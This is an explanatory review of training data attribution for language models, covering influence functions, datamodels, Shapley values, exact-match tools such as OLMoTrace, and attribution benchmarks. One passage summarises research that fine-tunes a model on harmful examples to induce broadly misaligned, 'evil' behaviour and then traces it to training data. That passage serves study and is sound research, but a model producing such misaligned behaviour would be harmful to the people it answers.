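# Training data attribution, and whether findings from small models hold for large commercial language models

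## How training data shapes a language model, and what attribution asks

Training data attribution estimates how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behaviour. The models here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An attribution method takes something a model did, such as one answer or a tendency across many answers, and scores each training document by how much it contributed. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, still describe finding the training data that most influenced an output as an open problem.

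Most of the evidence comes from small models that researchers trained themselves, on text whose contents they knew. Most models in everyday use are larger, and the companies that make them publish little about the training text.

### How a model learns from text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Those probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, has a vocabulary of 50,280 tokens, according to *Accelerating the Science of Language Models* (Groeneveld, Beltagy and colleagues, 2024). The larger version of OLMo has about 7 billion parameters.

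Training shows the model real text and measures how badly it predicted each next token. This measure is the loss. For a single token it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next: a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter, and each entry states how fast the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Training then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form the rule is

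new θ = θ − η ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, ∇L(θ) for the gradient of the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. OLMo's developers used a variant of this rule that rescales the step for each parameter, with a learning rate that peaked at 0.0003 for the larger model. Each step used about 4 million tokens, in 2,048 chunks of 2,048 tokens. The larger model went through 2.46 trillion tokens, which works out at nearly 600,000 steps.

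Attribution is hard because a typical document appears in one or a few of those steps, mixed with thousands of other chunks of text. It shifts billions of parameters by tiny amounts, and every later step shifts the same parameters again. The finished model contains no record of which document changed which parameter, so researchers have to infer a document's contribution, either by retraining the model without it or by calculating an influence function from gradients.

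Training begins with pretraining, the largest stage, in which a language model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. OLMo's developers drew their pretraining text from Dolma, a collection of about 2.7 trillion tokens in 4.4 billion documents. About 82% of the tokens come from web pages and about 0.14% from Wikipedia. Post-training is all the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant or agent. Groeneveld and colleagues post-trained OLMo first on example instructions with good answers, and then on data about which of two answers is preferable. Anthropic, a commercial developer, follows the same broad order. Its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes pretraining followed by "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to make the model an assistant with particular values.

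A model can learn a behaviour in pretraining or in fine-tuning, so researchers have to state which training set an attribution covers. A search of the pretraining text will miss the source of a behaviour that the model learned from a few thousand example answers during fine-tuning.

### Contributing to an answer and supporting it

*Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) gives separate names to the two meanings of "attribution" in this literature. Corroborative attribution means finding documents that support what an output states. Contributive attribution, which includes training data attribution, means finding the training documents that caused the model to produce that output.

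Corroborative and contributive attribution need different evidence. Any reliable document can corroborate a claim, regardless of which model made the claim or whether that model trained on the document. Contributive attribution is specific to one model and its training set. It compares that model with a counterfactual model trained the same way but without the document in question.

Researchers must also choose what counts as a difference between the two models. Most methods compare the loss, which can change even when the wording of the answer does not. Worledge and colleagues propose also comparing the meaning of the answers. In their example, a model gives the moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometres. If removing a document changed the answer to "at least 3,000 kilometres", the document contributed to the original answer. If the answer changed to 3,475,000 metres, the document did not contribute,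 because the claim is the same.

An example from Google DeepMind illustrates how a training passage can contribute to a model's answer without supporting it. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) gave an 8-billion-parameter model the words "Alemayehu Shumye died in the city of", and it correctly continued with Addis Ababa. An obituary, or any other document that reports where Shumye died, would support this answer. The passage that their method ranked as most influential was a biography of a different man, Alemayehu G. Mariam, a political scientist in California who writes about human rights in Ethiopia. The second was a one-line comment on a song with "Addis Ababa" in its title. Neither passage mentions Shumye. The model plausibly had little information about Shumye and guessed from the association between names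 and countries, as the researchers suggest for cases of this kind. However, the ranking is an estimate from gradients, and nobody retrained the model without the biography to see whether the answer changed.

The same gap appears in the averages. For about 5,400 facts, Chang and colleagues searched all 365 million passages of the model's pretraining text with their influence method and with BM25, a standard search formula that matches words and doesn't use the model. BM25 placed a passage supporting the fact among its top ten results for 84.5% of the facts, compared with 51.5% for the influence method. The researchers then gave the finished model one more training step on each retrieved passage. Passages from the influence method raised the probability of the correct answer by 2.11% on average, and those from BM25 by only 0.83%, even though BM25 had found supporting passages more often. This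 test is weaker than retraining the model without a passage, because taking one extra step on a passage at the end of training is different from never having seen it.

They also found that as models grew and trained on more text, the two rankings became more similar, and the influential passages more often stated the fact itself. Small models may therefore rely on loosely related text partly because they are small.

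### Who wants attributions, and for what

Researchers want to explain a model's behaviour, including its mistakes. Chang and colleagues traced 1,592 answers that their scoring had marked wrong and found a supporting passage in the training text for 28.5% of them. Many of these answers were correct but missing from the reference list. For example, the model continued "Ricky Gervais works as" with "actor", while the list had "comedian", and he is both. Most of the other influential passages matched only part of a name or place, which suggests that the model was guessing.

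Developers have a more practical interest, since they must choose training text before paying for a large run. *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025) describes how they usually train small models on the candidate data, study how those models behave, and select data for the large model accordingly. The small model is called a proxy model, and it is used to predict cheaply how a data choice will affect the target model, the larger one the developer wants to draw a conclusion about. Attribution scores can guide the selection, but Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining*, warn against just adding more of whatever was influential before, because text that helped to form an ability may add little once the model has it. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, compared existing attribution methods at selecting data, filtering toxic or biased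 text, and tracing facts, and found that no method was best at all three.

An auditor may need to establish where a model got a piece of information, and similar wording is poor evidence of that. *DataDignity* (2026) tested methods on plain, disguised and indirect prompts, and concluded that a document closely resembling an answer may not be the one that supplied its crucial fact. To show that a model memorised a text, Worledge and colleagues would require both an exact match and evidence that the text strongly influenced the output.

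Rights holders have the most demanding requirements. Authors who seek payment for the use of their work need to know how much it contributed, so a method that misses a major contributor or gives a different list each time would not work for them. A person who asks for the deletion of personal data under European law needs assurance that the data no longer affect the model. A method that finds no influence from the data gives that assurance only if it would have detected any that remained. Present methods do not clearly meet these requirements. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (2026), which presents a method for image generators, advises caution in using its estimates to divide compensation or assess copyright infringement.

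### Why direct tests use small models

The direct way to learn how a document affected a model is to retrain the model without it and compare the two. Chance also affects training, for example through the order of the text, so researchers average over several runs. Testing each of the 365 million passages in the Google DeepMind study this way would take hundreds of millions of training runs, and Chang and colleagues note that pretraining a large model even once is expensive.

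The computing needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens. A model with a fiftieth of the parameters, trained on a fiftieth of the text, needs about 1/2,500 as much computing. The computing used for one large run could therefore train thousands of small models.

The test also needs the training data, which few developers of large models publish. Three degrees of openness matter here:

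- A fully open model comes with its parameters, training data and training code. OLMo is one, and outsiders can reconstruct the exact contents of every training step from the published files.
- An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, whether or not its data are public. Google DeepMind's Gemma 4 family is an example, with versions from before and after the training that makes it follow instructions.
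- A production model is one that a company runs as a commercial service, usually with undisclosed data and size.

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) examines what researchers can soundly conclude from models with different degrees of openness. Researchers can use a closed service to prove that a behaviour exists, but it is a poor basis for explaining that behaviour, partly because the company may change the model or add hidden instructions and filters. Open weights remove much of that difficulty, but some explanations still require the training data or code.

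### The sizes of studied and commercial models

Models in published attribution studies range from tens of millions of parameters to tens of billions. The data experiments that Matlin and colleagues review used models of 125 million to 9 billion parameters. Work on larger models has usually been limited in scope. Chang and colleagues write that, before their own study, researchers who applied attribution to models with billions of parameters searched a small part of the pretraining text, and did so for fewer than 100 model predictions.

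No comparable figures are public for the leading commercial models. Anthropic's description of how it trained Claude Fable 5.1 names broad sources (public web text, public and private datasets, text generated by other models) but gives no count of parameters or tokens. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, lists the parameter count, architecture, training data and methods of the preceding Claude Fable 5 as undisclosed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives the model's price and the amount of text it can take in at once. APXML's *GPT-6 Astra*, a third-party catalogue entry, marks both parameters and architecture "Undisclosed".

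The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, partly so that people can exercise their copyright and data protection rights, as Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) explain in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. In March 2026, ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) reported that only four providers had complied. Enforcement began on 2 August, and AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* page now counts 80 summaries and another 46 models that apparently lack one. The summaries give only a broad range for the amount of data and a yes or no for each category of source, according to *EU AI Act — AI training-data transparency*, a site that compiles them. An author may learn from a summary that a company used web text, but it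 does not include the documents that an attribution method would have to score.

| Model | Parameters | What outsiders can learn about the training text | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's attribution study | 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion | Named public corpus, 160 billion tokens | Chang and colleagues |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | Full text and its order, at least 2 trillion tokens | Groeneveld and colleagues |
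| Gemma 4 | Up to 31 billion | Summary, graded C+ for transparency | Google DeepMind; AI Accountability Lab |
| GPT-6 Astra | Undisclosed | Summary, graded C+ for transparency | APXML; AI Accountability Lab |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Undisclosed | Summary, graded C for transparency | Anthropic; AI Accountability Lab |

An experiment by Coalson and colleagues (2025) shows roughly how far the direct evidence extends. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web text and estimated which tokens did most to make its output toxic. Penalising those tokens during pretraining cut toxicity four- to tenfold in models of up to 1 billion parameters, so a choice made with a proxy model worked for a target about six times its size. However, all the models trained on the same slice of one corpus, and Matlin and colleagues, who discuss the experiment, point out that the result may not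 carry over to other text.

A production model has different training text and post-training from the small model studied in its place, and it may be larger by a factor that nobody outside the company can calculate. Under what conditions can a researcher conclude that a data effect found in a small model also holds for a large commercial one?

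## Choosing what change to the data to ask about

To test whether a data effect found in a small model also holds in a large one, researchers must first define the effect. An attribution compares a model with a counterfactual one trained on different data, so they must decide how the training data differ, how finely to divide the data, and what to measure in both models. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *LoRIF* that the main families of attribution methods answer related but different questions. Two methods can therefore rank the same documents differently without either being wrong.

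### Removing, reweighting or replacing text

The most direct change is to remove one example, or a group of examples, and retrain. A researcher can instead give an example slightly more weight during training, or replace the mixture, meaning the proportions in which the training text draws on its sources. Matlin and colleagues treat these as separate counterfactuals. If f(D) is the measured behaviour of a model trained on dataset D, they are:

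- Removal of an example z: f(D) − f(D without z). A positive value means that z raised f.
- Reweighting of z: the rate at which f changes as the weight of z rises slightly above 1.
- Replacement of mixture w by mixture w′: f(D with w′) − f(D with w).

An estimate of the effect of one kind of change to the data does not justify a conclusion about another. Reweighting gives a slope, which is the rate at which the model's behavior changes with an example's weight at the current dataset. Removal takes that weight from 1 to 0, and the slope may change on the way. A new mixture is a much bigger change. *Small-to-Large Generalization* reports on models trained on ten datasets, six of which each came from a single source, such as Wikipedia. Moving from one single-source dataset to another replaces most of the text at once, so slopes for individual documents are likely to be a poor guide to the result.

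When designing a removal experiment, researchers also have to decide whether to replace the removed text. To keep the number of training tokens fixed, they can repeat the remaining text more often or add new text. Otherwise, the training run is shorter. This choice hardly matters when removing one document, but it can matter when removing a tenth of the corpus.

### Tokens, documents, sources and topics

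Matlin and colleagues advise matching the unit of attribution to the unit that the developer can change. The toxicity experiment by Coalson and colleagues shows why. They first scored whole documents, and removing the highest-scoring 10% cut toxicity by no more than 10%. Removing half of all documents cut it by 33%, but also made the model 21% worse on perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Penalising about 2% of individual tokens worked far better. According to Matlin and colleagues, the document scores had mixed up toxic passages with common function words and with stray tokens in harmless text.

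Larger units suit other purposes. A developer negotiating with publishers needs a value for each source, and someone who wants to know what kind of text causes a problem needs documents grouped by topic. But broad groups can hide opposing effects, since a source may contain some documents that strengthen a behaviour and others that weaken it.

### What to measure

The usual measure is the loss on one particular answer, but this loss can change for reasons unrelated to why the model picks that answer over others. For example, if removing some geography text halves the probability of both "Paris" and "Lyon", the loss on "Paris" rises, but "Paris" is still more likely than "Lyon" by the same ratio.

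Measuring the difference between the scores of two answers avoids this problem. In *Datamodels*, Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022) measured the margin in image classifiers, which is the score of the correct label minus the highest score among the wrong labels. They preferred this to recording only whether the classifier was right, because the margin keeps information about the model's confidence.

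Some behaviours do not correspond to any single answer. Flattery can take countless wordings, and Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, argue that an attribution based on one flattering reply tends to return training text that shares its words. They measure a direction in the model's activations instead. Activations are the numbers that a layer of the network computes for a given input. If a(x) is the list of activations for input x, and v is a direction that researchers have linked to a trait such as flattery, the measured behaviour is

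f = v · a(x)

and the attribution estimates which training examples raise this number. The rest of the calculation is the same as for an ordinary influence function.

Kowal and colleagues tested the idea on emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, on four datasets that were half harmless examples and half harmful ones, such as bad medical advice or insecure code. They ranked the examples, removed the top ones, retrained the model, and had another language model score its answers for "evil" from 0 to 100. On every dataset, removing the examples ranked highest by Concept Influence worked better than removing those ranked highest by influence functions based on answers. On the insecure code dataset, training on all the examples gave a score near 1, while training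 on only the most influential ones gave a score about ten times higher. Because they retrained the model, these results are better evidence than a ranking that only looks plausible.

They also grouped training examples by topic using a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into features that often match recognisable subjects. One fine-tuned model had given a violent answer to a question about revenge, and the answer happened to mention identity checks and free speech law. Among the top topics for this answer, the ordinary influence function ranked legal terms, tax relief and culinary experiences, while Concept Influence ranked historical oppression, conspiracy theories and criminality.

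The result depends on v being a good measure of the trait. A faster method, which only checks how strongly each training example activates v, took 57 seconds for 1,000 examples, while Concept Influence took 1,170. The faster method sometimes failed completely on a dataset of wrong maths solutions, which look nothing like the trait.

*Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) reports that no small subset of examples was critical to learning a concept. Kowal and colleagues' later finding that a few examples can dominate is compatible with this, because they asked which examples push a model along a fixed direction, whereas the 2023 study examined which examples are needed for a model to form the concept at all.

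### One document or the whole group

The leave-one-out effect of an example z, and the effect of a group G, are

LOO(z) = f(D) − f(D without z)

Group(G) = f(D) − f(D without G)

Different changes to the data can have very different effects. Suppose only two documents in the training set, A and B, state a particular fact. A model trained on either or both answers a question about that fact correctly with probability 0.9, and a model trained on neither does so with probability 0.1.

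If a researcher removes document A, the model still learns the fact from document B and its probability of stating the fact stays at 0.9, so the leave-one-out effect of A is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. The same holds for B. Removing both lowers the probability to 0.1, so the group effect is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Someone who looked only at leave-one-out effects would conclude that neither document mattered. Adding each document separately to an empty set and summing the effects overstates their joint effect. Each document alone raises the probability by 0.8, and the sum of 1.6 is twice the true joint effect.

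Many methods estimate a group's effect by adding up individual scores. This is attractive because researchers can compute each score once and reuse it for groups of any size, as *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) explains. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) show that influence functions add up because of the approximation they use, but the true effects of retraining do not necessarily add up. They retrained small models without groups of similar examples and compared the real effects with the sums. The rank correlation was strong for some datasets and close to zero for others. Correcting for overlap between examples raised the correlation in all six settings, by up to 0.67.

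The error also makes data selection worse in practice. Heo and colleagues used attribution scores to choose 5% of a pool of instruction data for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B. Choosing the examples with the highest individual scores gave an average of 57.3 across seven tasks, below the 63.0 from choosing at random, probably because the top examples resembled each other. With the correction, the average was 66.9.

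### Dividing the effect with the Shapley value

A group effect of 0.8 does not tell a developer how much to credit each document. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, proposed using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint reward among players. For a training set of n examples it is

φ(z) = (1/n) Σ [f(S with z) − f(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S that leaves out z, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets of the same size as S. Equivalently, if the examples are added one at a time, the Shapley value is the change in f when z is added, averaged over all possible orders.

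With two documents, A comes first in half of the orderings and raises the probability by 0.8. In the other half, it comes second and adds nothing. Its Shapley value is therefore 0.4, as is B's.

Ghorbani and Zou justify the rule with three fairness conditions. An example that never changes the result should get a value of zero, two interchangeable examples should get equal values, and if performance is a sum of separate scores, an example's value should be the sum of its values for each score. Leave-one-out effects also meet these conditions, but they fail another one from the standard definition in game theory, which is that the values must add up to the whole effect. In the example, the rule's values add up to the whole effect of 0.8 (0.4 + 0.4), while the leave-one-out effects add up to 0.

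A document's Shapley value does not predict the effect of deleting it. Deleting A alone changes nothing, whatever its value. The value also depends on the rest of the data. If a third document stated the same fact, each of the three would have a value of about 0.27. In a payment scheme based on these values, an author's share would fall because other people had copied the work, which the scheme's designers might or might not want.

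The calculation requires training on every possible subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each added example, so even 22 examples have about 4.2 million subsets. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orders, and stop partway through an order once further data barely change the result. They also valued whole sources of data. For a model that predicted disease from the records of 22 British health centres, Nottingham had a clearly negative value for colon cancer. They suggest that its patients were unusual, because age, the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the wider population, did not separate healthy from diagnosed patients there.

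### Retraining on random subsets

A datamodel predicts the output of a trained model from the list of examples it was trained on. The linear version is

g(S) = w₀ + the sum of wᵢ over the examples i in S

where each weight wᵢ is the fixed amount that example i contributes whenever it is present. To find the weights, Ilyas and colleagues draw many random subsets, each containing a fraction α of the training set. They train a model on each subset, record its output on the test example, and fit the weights by linear regression, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. The predicted effect of removing a group is then the sum of its weights.

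The regression predicted margins well for image classifiers. On subsets it had not used, predicted and actual margins had a correlation above 0.99, after averaging over 100 models per subset to reduce chance variation. When deliberately chosen groups were removed from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, the correlation was 0.96.

Training the models takes most of the computation, as *DsDm* (2024) also notes. Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 CIFAR-10 models, each on a random half of the data, and used the same models for every test image. Each model took 17 seconds to train on one graphics processor, for a total of about 59 processor-days. Across all datasets and subset sizes, they trained about four million models. If a language model took a day to train on the same processor, 300,000 runs would take more than 800 years.

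The choice of α also changes the answer. In the two-document example, suppose each document enters a subset independently with probability α. Regression without the penalty gives each document a weight of 0.8 × (1 − α). At α = 0.5 the weight is 0.4, which in this example equals the Shapley value. At α = 0.75 it is 0.2, and near α = 1 it approaches the leave-one-out effect of zero, because the other document is almost always present. Ilyas and colleagues likewise explain that small subsets reveal dependence on large groups of examples, while large subsets reveal dependence on a few. No linear function fits the two-document example exactly. At α = 0.5 the fitted one predicts probabilities of 0.3 with neither document, 0.7 with one and 1.1 with both.

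In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in a language model. They fine-tuned the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo 1,000 times, each time on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records. For 100 of the questions, the data included five nearly identical answers. Training on a record lowered the average loss on that record by 1.41 if it was unique, but by only 0.50 if it had near-duplicates. Yet the models reproduced the duplicated answers much more closely than the unique ones, with an average similarity score of 0.36 compared with 0.07. A small reduction in loss from training on a single record therefore does not show that the model failed to memorise its content. In an ordinary training run, with all five versions present, removing one would probably have an even smaller effect.

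Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, try to keep the random subsets without retraining the model on each one. They trained small add-ons that shift the outputs of one fixed language model, each imitating the effect of training on a particular subset. Their main experiments used models of 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters, and the largest experiment covered about 11.4 million examples with only 1,000 subsets. To recover a score for each example from so few measurements, they assume that only a small number of examples matter for any prediction and that the effects of those examples add up. The effects don't add up when two documents state the same fact.

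### Effects over many training runs

Retraining on the same text with a new random seed, which sets the starting parameters and the order of the data, gives a somewhat different model. Comparing one model trained with a document to one trained without it therefore mixes the effect of the document with the effect of the seed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by treating training as drawing a model at random from a distribution that depends on the dataset. It defines a document's effect as the change in that distribution when the document is removed.

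The simplest measure is the change in the average:

mean effect of z = E[f(D)] − E[f(D without z)]

where E stands for the average over training runs. Small effects are expensive to measure in this way. Suppose that the probability of an answer varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that removing a document lowers the average by 0.01. To bring the standard error down to half the effect, a researcher needs about 800 runs with the document and 800 without it. An effect half as large needs four times as many. Earlier studies had found that influence functions predict leave-one-out retraining poorly, and some took this as a failure of the method. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that the prediction may be sound and the retraining result too noisy to confirm it.

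An average can also stay the same when the spread of outcomes changes. An average probability of 0.9 could mean that every run gives 0.9, or that nine runs in ten give 1 and the tenth gives 0. Mlodozeniec and colleagues therefore also measure the change in variance and the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly how far the outcomes must move to turn one distribution into the other. In a small artificial regression task, the example with the largest effect on the distribution was not the one with the largest effect on the average. Removing it changed the average only modestly but made the results of retraining much more uncertain. The linear datamodeling score, a common test of attribution methods, compares only averages.

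A released commercial model usually comes from one long training run. An average effect over many small models describes what tends to happen when developers train on certain text, but a particular released model may differ from that average by chance, even if its developer used the same data and methods.

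## Searching the training text for matches

Retraining on random subsets takes hundreds or thousands of training runs. Searching the training text for passages that resemble the output takes much less computation because it requires no retraining. The simplest searches use only the text and the output, not the model.

Researchers can look for identical runs of words, rank documents by the words they share with the output, or compare meanings. These searches can give different results for the same output. For example, a model writes "The Space Needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", which is close to a sentence that OLMo produced in a demonstration. Suppose that the training text contains three related sentences:

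- The Space Needle was built by private investors.
- A monorail was built for the 1962 World Fair.
- Seattle's landmark tower went up in time for the 1962 exposition.

Only the sentence about Seattle's tower supports the model's claim.

### Finding identical spans

Reading trillions of tokens for every query would take too long, so the search needs an index. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) builds one from a suffix array. A suffix is everything from one position to the end of the text, and a suffix array lists all the positions in the alphabetical order of their suffixes. The six suffixes of "aabaca", in alphabetical order, are a, aabaca, abaca, aca, baca and ca. Counting from zero, they start at positions 5, 0, 1, 3, 2 and 4, so the suffix array is those numbers in that order. Suffixes with the same beginning are next to each other in this order. To count how often "a" occurs,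 a program finds the first and last entries whose suffixes begin with "a" and counts the entries in that range, which gives four.

Each step of a lookup halves the remaining range, so searching a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps. The index uses 7 bytes per token, 2 for the token itself and 5 for its entry in the array. Liu and colleagues indexed 5 trillion tokens in total. Counting the occurrences of a phrase in a collection of 1.4 trillion tokens took less than 20 milliseconds on average.

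OLMoTrace applies this index to whole answers. It is a public tool from Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe how it searches all the training data of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, including the post-training data. This amounts to 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool looks for spans of the answer that meet three conditions:

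- The span appears word for word at least once in the training data.
- It has no full stop or line break except at its end, and it doesn't begin or end partway through a word.
- It is not part of a longer span that meets the other two conditions.

In the example, the longest match starting at "The" is "The Space Needle was built", from the sentence about investors. The longest match starting at "was" is "was built for the 1962 World Fair", from the sentence about the monorail. Every other match lies inside one of these two, so the last condition excludes it.

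The answers in Liu and colleagues' speed test averaged 458 tokens, and an answer of that length contains about 105,000 spans. OLMoTrace avoids checking them all by running one search from each token, for all the text from there to the end of the answer. The corpus rarely contains all of that text, but the search ends at the point in the sorted list where it would have been. One of the two entries next to that point matches the start of the text, and no other entry matches more of it.

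OLMoTrace next estimates how likely each span is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens. It keeps the least likely spans, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, which favours long spans with unusual words. OLMoTrace then fetches up to ten documents for each span and merges overlapping spans into a single highlight. Finding the spans and fetching the documents took an average of 4.46 seconds per answer on one machine without graphics processors.

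The merged highlights can mislead users. If the tool kept both spans in the example, it would highlight the whole sentence, even though no training document contains that sentence and neither matching document supports the claim. *Going beyond open data* (Liu, 2025) tells users that a highlighted span may come from parts of several documents.

According to Ai2's *Olmo 3* (2025), OLMoTrace now also works with the Olmo 3 family, whose main pretraining mix has 5.9 trillion tokens. At the end of November 2026, Ai2 still listed the Playground, the website that offers OLMoTrace, among its services. The method would work for any language model, but it requires all the training data, so outsiders can't use it on most production models.

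### Ranking by shared words or similar meaning

BM25 ranks documents by the words they share with a query, in any order. A common version of the formula is

score(D) = Σ IDF(w) × f(k + 1) / (f + k(1 − b + b × |D| / average length))

The sum runs over the words w in the query, where f is the number of times w occurs in document D and |D| is its length. IDF(w), the inverse document frequency, is roughly the logarithm of the total number of documents divided by the number that contain w, so rare words count for more. The constant k, often about 1.5, limits the benefit of repetition. At that value, ten occurrences of a word in a document of average length count only about 2.2 times as much as one. The constant b, often about 0.75, corrects for long documents, which contain more of the query's words by chance.

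Suppose a corpus has a million documents. "Needle" occurs in 1,000 of them, which gives it a weight of 6.9. The weights are 5.3 for "1962" (5,000 documents), 3.9 for "space" and "fair" (20,000 each), 3.0 for "built" (50,000) and 2.3 for "world" (100,000). Words such as "the" have weights near zero. If each of the three training sentences is a document of average length, the one about the monorail scores 14.5 and the one about investors 13.8. The one about Seattle's tower scores only 5.3, because "1962" is the only informative word it shares with the output.

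OLMoTrace uses BM25 only to order the documents its exact search has found. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the relevance of these documents in 98 conversations. It rated 63% of the first-ranked documents and 55% of the top five as relevant. Even after ranking, many of the documents a user sees share a phrase with the answer but are about something else.

Embedding search can find the sentence about Seattle's tower. An embedding model turns a text into a list of several hundred numbers, and its developers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A researcher computes one list for each document in advance and another for the output, then ranks the documents by cosine similarity:

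cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

The cosine similarity of the lists u and v is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. "Went up" and "was built" can therefore count as similar even though they share no words. This search takes more computation, because a neural network has to process every document. It is also less exact about facts. A sentence stating that the tower went up for a 1972 exposition would probably score almost as high as the correct one.

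### What a match establishes

An exact match shows that the text was in the corpus, but not that the model's output depended on it. Short matches are common even in human-written text. Liu and colleagues used infini-gram to compare human-written documents with a corpus of 360 billion tokens, after removing from the corpus documents that overlapped heavily with them. The median token still followed a run of six tokens that occurred somewhere in the corpus. Chance matches should be longer in a corpus of several trillion tokens.

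Researchers who study memorisation require much longer matches. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *How much more extraction risk do we find*, give 50 tokens as the shortest output the field tends to accept as evidence of memorisation. OLMoTrace's spans stop at the end of a sentence, so most are probably shorter than 50 tokens, and a long copied passage would appear as several highlights.

A longer match can also have more than one explanation. OLMo correctly solved a competition problem that involved counting the ways to choose 4 things from 10, and OLMoTrace found the line of working, which ends in 210, word for word in the post-training data. Liu suggests that the model could easily have memorised the line, but a model that had learned to do such calculations would write the same one. Testing OLMo on similar calculations that appear nowhere in the corpus would help to show which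 explanation is right.

Finding matching text in the training data cannot show why a model produced an output, although Ai2 promises in its announcement of Olmo 3 that users of the tool can see "not only what the model is doing, but why". Liu and colleagues themselves warn against treating the retrieved documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence for what it states.

### Causes that share no words with the output

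A search can also miss the text that mattered. In code, renaming variables is enough to hide a source from exact matching. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested this by renaming variables and using OLMoTrace to search for the original code. It reports that OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, which rarely contain a renamed variable. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points lower than a competing method on a 100-point measure of how highly each ranked the true source. It did worse because the new names had broken the code into short fragments that many other programs also contained.

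Judgements are even harder to trace. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) applied OLMoTrace's method to moral decisions by the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Of the words that matched the training data, 86% were in the model's reasoning, 12% in its explanation and only about 1% in the decision itself. Length may explain part of the difference, since a decision can be a single word. Searching for wording that short can reveal almost nothing about where the judgement came from.

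General abilities may depend on text, such as novels, that doesn't resemble the test questions. In *Capability Provenance in Language Models*, Riedl (2026) used gradients to estimate which kinds of pretraining text support social reasoning in a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Scores for individual documents were too noisy, so Riedl combined them into 576 groups by topic and format. Literature was among the topics with high scores for SocialIQA, a set of questions about everyday social situations. Riedl then used unlearning, which is further training meant to make a model forget chosen material. Unlearning high-scoring topics such as literature lowered the model's SocialIQA score more than unlearning randomly chosen text.

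### Testing searches on invented articles

To measure how often a search finds the right source, researchers need to know what that source is. For *DataDignity*, a team at Microsoft built FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about people, places and concepts that don't exist. Language models wrote the articles, and the team removed near-duplicates and any title that seemed to refer to something real. A model trained on FakeWiki should have no other source for these facts.

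To make the search difficult, the team then generated paraphrases of each article and a "camouflaged" version, which hides the same facts in an article on an unrelated topic. They also generated decoys, which they call anti-documents, that keep the article's subject and most of its wording but leave out or change the facts needed to answer the test questions. A search that matches only on topic should rank the decoys highly.

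They further trained nine open-weight models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles and their variants. They then asked the models five short questions about each article, none of which had appeared in training. They asked each question plainly and in four altered forms, and had each method search for the source of every answer. A method succeeded if its top ten results included the original article or another version with the right facts. The table gives the percentage of successes, averaged over the nine models.

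| Form of the question | Best text search | SteerFuse | Trained scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 55.7 | 69.2 | 77.2 |
| Key words replaced by unrelated ones | 39.1 | 30.5 | 44.4 |
| Set in a role-play | 42.9 | 50.1 | 62.5 |
| Surrounded by irrelevant text | 36.7 | 47.0 | 59.2 |
| Indirect | 12.0 | 14.5 | 17.7 |
| Average | 37.3 | 42.3 | 52.2 |

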